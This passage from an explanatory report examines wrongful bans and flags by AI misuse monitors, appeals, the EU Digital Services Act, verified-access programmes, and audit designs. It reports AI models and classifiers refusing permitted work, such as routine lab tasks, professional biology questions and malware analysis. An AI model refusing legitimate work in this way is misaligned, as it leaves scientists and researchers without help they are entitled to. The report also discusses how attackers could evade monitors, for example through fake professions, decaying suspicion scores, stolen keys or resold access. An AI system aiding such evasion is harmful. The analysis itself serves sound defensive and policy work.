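If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of those won, there were 105,000 wrong bans. If only a tenth appealed and half of those won, there were 840,000, or about 7% of all bans. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which estimate is closer. Applying the 10.6% appeal success rate to every ban would be a mistake, because a spammer who loses a thousand automated accounts has little reason to appeal.

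The share of errors that are reversed could also differ between groups. Suppose a company wrongly bans 1,000 fluent English speakers and 1,000 people who write English poorly. Among the fluent speakers, 40% appeal and half of those succeed, which produces 200 reversals. In the other group, 20% appeal and 30% of those succeed, which produces 60. If the company counted its mistakes by reversals, it would find more than three times as many among fluent speakers, even though it wrongly banned the same number of people in each group. If it then used successful appeals to retrain its classifier, it would mostly correct the mistakes that affect fluent speakers.

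These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't break down its totals by language, country or profession, but there are reasons to expect such a gap. An appeal depends on a written explanation, which is harder to give in a second language. Some people may also be afraid to appeal, since OpenAI warns that misusing its complaints process can lead to further action. The evidence that connections help is anecdotal but more direct, because Noah and Rodney both got help that an ordinary user couldn't count on. On OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained of not having thousands of followers to make noise with.

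A company's choice of denominator can make errors look rarer. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) quotes a Meta executive's estimate from January 2025 that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. In more recent reports, Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Meta says it has reduced its errors since the first estimate, but much of the difference comes from dividing by all posts instead of by removals.

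### What a wrong flag costs

The most immediate loss is often stored work. The forum user rvarella had years of work in ChatGPT, and staff suggested requesting a copy through OpenAI's privacy portal. Anthropic lets banned users export their own data, but may restrict what they can get depending on the alleged violation. A toxicologist wrongly suspected of a serious violation could therefore lose access to more of her notes than someone suspected of a minor one.

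A successful appeal may not repair all the damage. The VPN site's article mentions a ChatGPT subscriber who got an apology and a restored account, but on the free plan. People can also lose income while their accounts are closed. SmarterArticles describes Jasmine Ault, a consultant in Toronto who used social media to attract clients and could no longer show them her portfolio after Meta closed her accounts. Meta hasn't said publicly which rule it based the ban on, so it isn't clear whether the ban was wrong.

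Someone who loses a chatbot account can usually switch to a competitor, though perhaps to a weaker model. Losing a Google account can also mean losing email, photos and the ability to reset other passwords. After Noah's ban, which Google says had nothing to do with AI, several developers said they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts. One of them, Steve Yegge, said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again.

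Angry posts show that people intend to censor their questions, but they don't show how much people actually do. An AI company could measure this by comparing the number of questions about poisons before and after a widely reported wave of bans, with questions about an unrelated subject as a control. It would still have trouble telling how much of any drop came from toxicologists who gave up and how much from poisoners who were deterred.

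The companies' enforcement figures cover bans and appeals but leave out nearly all of this harm, including hours of lost work, abandoned projects and questions that people decided not to ask. A developer that relied on these figures to choose its threshold would underestimate *B*, the harm from a wrong block.

### How far the EU's Digital Services Act helps

The Digital Services Act requires some measures that companies otherwise offer voluntarily. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information for their users. A hosting service that suspends someone because their content is illegal or breaks its terms must give clear and specific reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. OpenAI says it "may notify" users, which is a weaker commitment than Article 17 requires.

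Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which also distribute their users' content to the public. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and can't decide them by automated means alone. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, though its rulings don't bind the platform.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a private conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but it doesn't specify whether those include a ban over private questions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law.

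A customised chatbot that someone publishes for others fits the definition of platform content fairly well, but the toxicologist's questions don't, because nobody distributes them to the public. Storing her chats might still count as hosting, which would give her a right to reasons for a ban but not to the complaints process that platforms have to offer. A fallback is even harder to classify, since she gets an answer and keeps her account.

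The Act could also increase reports to the police. Article 18 requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If that duty covers chatbots, it could apply to cases that don't meet OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for the extra duties, which are mainly to assess and reduce risks to society and to undergo independent audits. Articles 17 and 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to hosting services and platforms, so the search engine designation doesn't by itself give a banned user a right to reasons or an appeal.

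The designation may help indirectly, because the risk assessments have to cover effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and non-discrimination. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI whether its safeguards block speakers of some languages more often than others. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

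## Verified access and other ways to reduce wrong flags

Verified access lets a toxicologist explain who she is before a monitor flags her, rather than afterward in an appeal. The company checks her identity and purpose, then relaxes some of its safeguards for her account. The check adds evidence about her that her questions can't contain, so it can prevent innocent matches that no improvement to the classifier would.

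### What happens to people who don't verify

Suppose 60% of the 2,000 adjacent users in the invented service verify, and the monitor then flags 1% of them instead of 30%.

| Adjacent users | Number | Share flagged | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 1,200 | 1% | 12 |
| Unverified | 800 | 30% | 240 |

Wrong flags on adjacent users fall from 600 to 252, and 95% of those that remain fall on the unverified 40%.

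An unverified user's chance of a wrong flag is still 30%, but the company now has more reason to suspect her. Before the programme, 20 of the 2,020 people who asked about dangerous subjects were attackers, or about 1%. If no attacker can pass the checks, the 20 are now among 820 unverified people, or 2.4%. The same result in odds is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{share of attackers who stay unverified}}{\text{share of innocent users who stay unverified}} = \frac{20}{2000} \times \frac{1}{0.4} = \frac{1}{40}$$

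This can change how the company should treat users who haven't verified. If a wrong block costs $200 and answering a harmful request costs $10,000, blocking makes sense when the probability that a request is harmful is above about 2%. Before the programme, the company should have answered the whole group, but now it should block the 800 who haven't verified. If it made the monitor sensitive enough to flag 75% of those 800, there would be 612 wrong flags on adjacent users, slightly more than with no programme.

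The effect gets stronger as more people join. If 90% of adjacent users verified, attackers would make up 9% of the rest.

However, staying unverified is evidence against someone only if they could have verified. Suppose 300 of the 800 live in a country where the company doesn't offer the programme. Innocent people and attackers there are equally unable to join, so the company learns nothing from their unverified status and shouldn't treat them more strictly than before.

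### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for security work

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its programme for security professionals with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
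| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Individuals need a paid plan and a physical government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details. A company's own red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A monitor can't tell from the text whether a test has this approval. Anthropic receives the confirmation as a general promise, not a contract for each job.

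Approved users get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. It also warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work by mistake. The biology safeguards don't change, so a hospital's red team can test the hospital's network but gets no extra help with toxicology.

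Penetration testers usually work for clients, but approval covers only an organisation's own systems by default. A testing firm needs a second approval before it can use this access for a client, and the target time for that approval is about a week.

Defense Access partly makes up for the classifiers' mistakes. In July Anthropic classed malware analysis as benign work that its classifiers should allow for everyone. But an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page, from October, says that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and invites people whose work is blocked to apply. So an analyst may have to show a passport to do work that the rules already allow.

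OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and bank-style know-your-customer checks. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is present at sign-in.

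Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Users need Red to get fewer refusals on the more capable Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised security model, also requires separate approval.

OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A harmless student who practises at home could do badly on the last criterion, because it measures how useful someone is.

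### Programmes for life scientists

Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants, without saying how many, and would expand access. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply to use Mythos.

Proving that someone is a scientist isn't enough to relax the safeguards. Anthropic's free and discounted plans for laboratories had 10,000 places in August, and the head of each laboratory had to verify their position. Fable still blocked professional biology questions from everyone on these plans.

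OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes how select institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. An institution must already have a service agreement with OpenAI and request an application through its account representative. OpenAI then considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and what it wants to do. Even for approved institutions, OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

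The other approach is a separate model for life sciences, GPT-Rosalind. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence. The model became available to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories, which apply as a group. This helps doctoral students whose supervisors apply, but not people who work outside a laboratory, such as a retired toxicologist who consults from home.

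Approved scientists don't escape monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access alongside safeguards in the model and the surrounding system.

### Who can't qualify

A freelance penetration tester can apply to Anthropic as an individual, but only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. To apply for Red Team Access as a small firm, she would need a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, in the firm's own name. Without either, the firm must be at least a year old and have two testers with offensive security certificates, which rules out a one-person firm.

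Students can get access through a university, but a penetration-testing class of 120 exceeds the 75-user limit. Anthropic gives access only to members of the team named in the application, and OpenAI rejects individual applicants under 18.

OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic considers whether local laws could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules may be reasonable, but an applicant can't exempt herself from them by showing that her own work is lawful.

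To get verified access, a security researcher who publishes under a pseudonym would have to give Anthropic or OpenAI her legal name. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data, and its staff may review conversations that the monitor flags. A reporter protecting a source may prefer frequent fallbacks to having conversations retained and possibly reviewed. All these programmes are for security work or life sciences, so someone who studies extremist propaganda cannot apply to any of them.

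Some people who seem to qualify fail verification. In a forum post, *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that Anthropic verified them instantly, while OpenAI turned them down even though they had passed its identity check. Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, describes being a certified bug bounty hunter whose ID and passport checks kept failing. These are individual accounts, and the reasons for the failures are unknown. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct.

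Verified users can also lose access without having done anything suspicious. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes a user who lost it when a paid plan lapsed and, after subscribing again, was only asked to retry verification. OpenAI also admits that it removed access from some Blue users because of its own technical error. They had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. If a business exceeds its seat limit for Red Team Access in Anthropic's developer console, even by one person, it loses that access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

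### The case for strict checks

A verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one, and a few impostors can undo the benefit of the programme. Suppose that in the invented service a wrong block costs $10 and answering a harmful request costs $10,000. The company should then answer verified users only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of their requests are harmful. If one attacker is verified alongside the 1,200 innocent people, and everyone sends the same number of requests, the harmful share is 1 in 1,201 and the company should answer. A second attacker raises the share to about 1 in 600, and the company should then block the whole group.

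Some users lie about who they are. Anthropic has described one who posed as a US defence manufacturer while working on an anti-torpedo weapon. An unsupported claim like that would not satisfy an application that requires a business registration number and evidence from public registries.

An attacker can also steal the account of someone who passed verification honestly. Software often connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anthropic requires organisations in the programme to replace these keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access and will require sign-in methods that resist phishing. OpenAI's security keys also guard against account theft. The secret used to sign in can't leave the physical device, so a thief who knows a tester's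 password still can't get in.

Another danger is that an approved firm could resell access with looser safeguards to people nobody has checked. The reseller account in Anthropic's orthopoxvirus case served more than a dozen customers. Anthropic's managed-service rules reduce this risk. When a verified security firm uses Claude for clients, only the firm's staff may write the prompts, and clients see only finished work.

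None of this shows what a verified person will do with the answer. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company's checks won't prevent all misuse and that they work alongside its other safeguards. A real virologist can have bad intentions or, as in the Soviet programme, may not know what the research is for.

Checks should be stricter for tools that pose more risk. Carter and Butchello (2026) develop this idea in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. They sort specialised biological models into four levels of risk. The lowest level includes a model that scores whether two proteins will interact, and the highest includes one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data.

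| Risk of the tool | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

Requirements for access are looser on the developer's servers because the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. To check that someone is legitimate, the developer might confirm an institutional email address. If users must also show a reason for access, it might hold a video call and look up their publications. If they need access for a specific project, it might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague. Companies that make synthetic DNA already use similar checks, and they check customers more thoroughly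 when an order includes sequences resembling those of pathogens or toxins.

Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They therefore allow a reasonable explanation when the usual documents are missing, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to judge these cases instead of an automated check. A toxicologist at a rural clinic with no website could qualify this way. The framework draws on case studies, interviews and a workshop, so it reflects expert judgement and does not measure how many honest users such checks reject. It also covers only specialised biological tools, while a chatbot answers everything from school homework to virology. A chatbot developer would have to decide which requests belong at which level.

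### Remedies that don't depend on identity

Some changes would help people who can't or won't verify.

| Remedy | What it could reduce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A second model that considers context | Mostly misreadings | It can't see a contract or an employer |
| Suspicion that expires | Flags caused by old requests, including other people's | Attackers can wait |
| Review before any account sanction | Wrong bans and suspensions | It takes staff time and may alert attackers |
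| Harmless test questions written by the affected professions | Misreadings and overly broad rules | Test questions aren't a sample of real use |
| Error rates published by field and language | Any wrong flags, through outside pressure | Attackers learn which cover story works best |

**A second model.** In Alfano and colleagues' test, language models wrongly flagged roughly half as many harmless security requests as the fast probe, though they caught slightly fewer harmful ones. But in biology, GPT-5.5 rejected a fifth of the routine laboratory tasks that Wintermute and colleagues asked it to check for possible danger. A second model would probably be more useful if the company gave it the user's verified profession, since some models in RefusalBench were very sensitive to this kind of context.

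**Suspicion that expires.** A live monitor could let each score in a cluster fade with age:

$$\text{current weight} = \text{original score} \times 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *t* is the age of the request in days and *h* is the number of days in which it loses half its weight. In the earlier anthrax example, a student's question on Thursday went to a second check because three strangers' scores added up to 1.85, above the threshold of 1.7. If scores had halved every seven days, Thursday's total would have been 1.53 and the student would have received an immediate answer. But the total on Wednesday, when the member of the criminal ring asked, would have been 1.69, so the criminal would have avoided the check too. It may be better to erase a score as soon as a reviewer or the second model finds the request harmless, and let only unresolved scores fade.

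**Review before a sanction.** A company could have a person review each account before banning it, but this would be expensive. Spending ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would have taken about 1,800 people working full-time. Those bans were for every kind of violation, though, and a company could review only the accounts it suspects because of their topics. Reviewers who see only the conversation would still uphold many wrong flags on adjacent users. They would do better if they could ask the toxicologist for evidence of her job while her account stayed open with a weaker model. Asking would warn a real attacker, so the company might have to skip this step when someone seems to be in immediate danger.

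**Test questions from the professions.** The result depends largely on which questions are asked. Many models answered every harmless prompt in SecureBio's test, while some systems refused most of Wintermute and colleagues' routine laboratory tasks. A developer choosing its own test could pick the more flattering one. Poison centres, testing firms and newspapers could write the questions instead, in the words their staff use, including staff who write in a second language. They should keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Developers would also have to report how many harmful requests they catch, because a monitor could avoid all wrong flags by allowing everything.

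Companies could publish separate error rates for toxicologists, penetration testers and Igbo speakers, which would make it harder to hide a high rate in a low average. These rates could also help attackers. If a company reported that it wrongly flagged 30% of toxicologists but only 1% of veterinarians, a poisoner could claim to be a veterinarian to avoid being flagged. The company could reduce this risk by publishing broad ranges after a delay and giving exact figures to auditors.

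### An audit that could measure the burden

To publish such rates, a company first has to find out who its users are and which of them are innocent. Auditors could do this confidentially if the company gave them its records of flags, fallbacks, sanctions and appeals.

**Sampling.** A random sample of all accounts would contain very few toxicologists, so the auditors should invite a random sample of users and also recruit people through hospitals, professional societies, security firms and newspapers. They should enrol people before looking at anyone's flags, then follow them for several months. Recruiting only current users would miss people the company had already banned, so the auditors should also invite banned users and report their results separately. Volunteers may differ from their colleagues, for example by being more cautious, so the auditors should compare the two sources of recruits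 to check for this.

For most other users, wrong flags may be so rare that this method fails. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 people would contain about one wrongly flagged person. The auditors could instead take a random sample of the company's flags on these users, judge what share are wrong and apply that share to all flags on them.

**Consent.** Participants should agree to let the auditors read specified conversations. They should be able to withdraw or to exclude some conversations. The company shouldn't learn who has joined, since it might treat them more leniently. Users who decline should face no penalty.

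**Independent labels.** Two specialists in the participant's field should judge each flagged conversation, along with some unflagged ones, without knowing which are which. A third should settle disagreements. The specialists should see evidence that the monitor lacked, such as an employment contract, and record whether each wrong flag was a misreading, an innocent match or a deliberate block. If the auditors can't tell whether someone was innocent, they should report the case as undecided and give the error rate twice, once counting all undecided cases as innocent and once counting them all as guilty.

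When a group is small, auditors should count people as well as requests, because they can learn little about other virologists from 200 blocked questions sent by one. Even then, small samples leave a lot of uncertainty.

| Innocent toxicologists sampled | Wrongly flagged | Plausible range for the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 (30%) | 19–44% |
| 200 | 60 (30%) | 24–37% |
| 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 27–33% |

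Comparing groups takes more people. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of native speakers and 10% of non-native speakers, the auditors need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they find no wrong flags among 200 speakers of a dialect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

**The effect of clustering.** To test whether other users' requests caused a wrong flag, which an error rate alone doesn't show, the auditors could replay the flagged request through a copy of the monitor after removing everyone else's requests from its memory. If the flag disappears, the grouping caused it. They could also have native and non-native speakers write the same harmless requests in their own words, add these to the copied traffic and compare which clusters the requests join. Using a copy protects volunteers from being banned for taking part and prevents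 their test requests from raising suspicion of real users.

**Privacy.** If a list connecting people's professions or languages to their flags leaked, it could expose which reporters were investigating a gang or which scientists worked with dangerous viruses. The auditors could keep the professions while the company keeps the flags, and link the two through random codes that they delete afterwards. They shouldn't publish results for very small groups, because "one toxicologist in Malawi" could identify someone. Asking users about their dialect is better than having a program guess it from their writing, which would often amount to guessing their ethnic background.

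A participating reporter can agree to share her own conversations, but she can't consent for a source who appears in them. Instead, the auditors could ask reporters to write realistic questions about invented investigations. The auditors would then learn how the monitor responds to such questions, but not how often it has flagged reporters doing real work.
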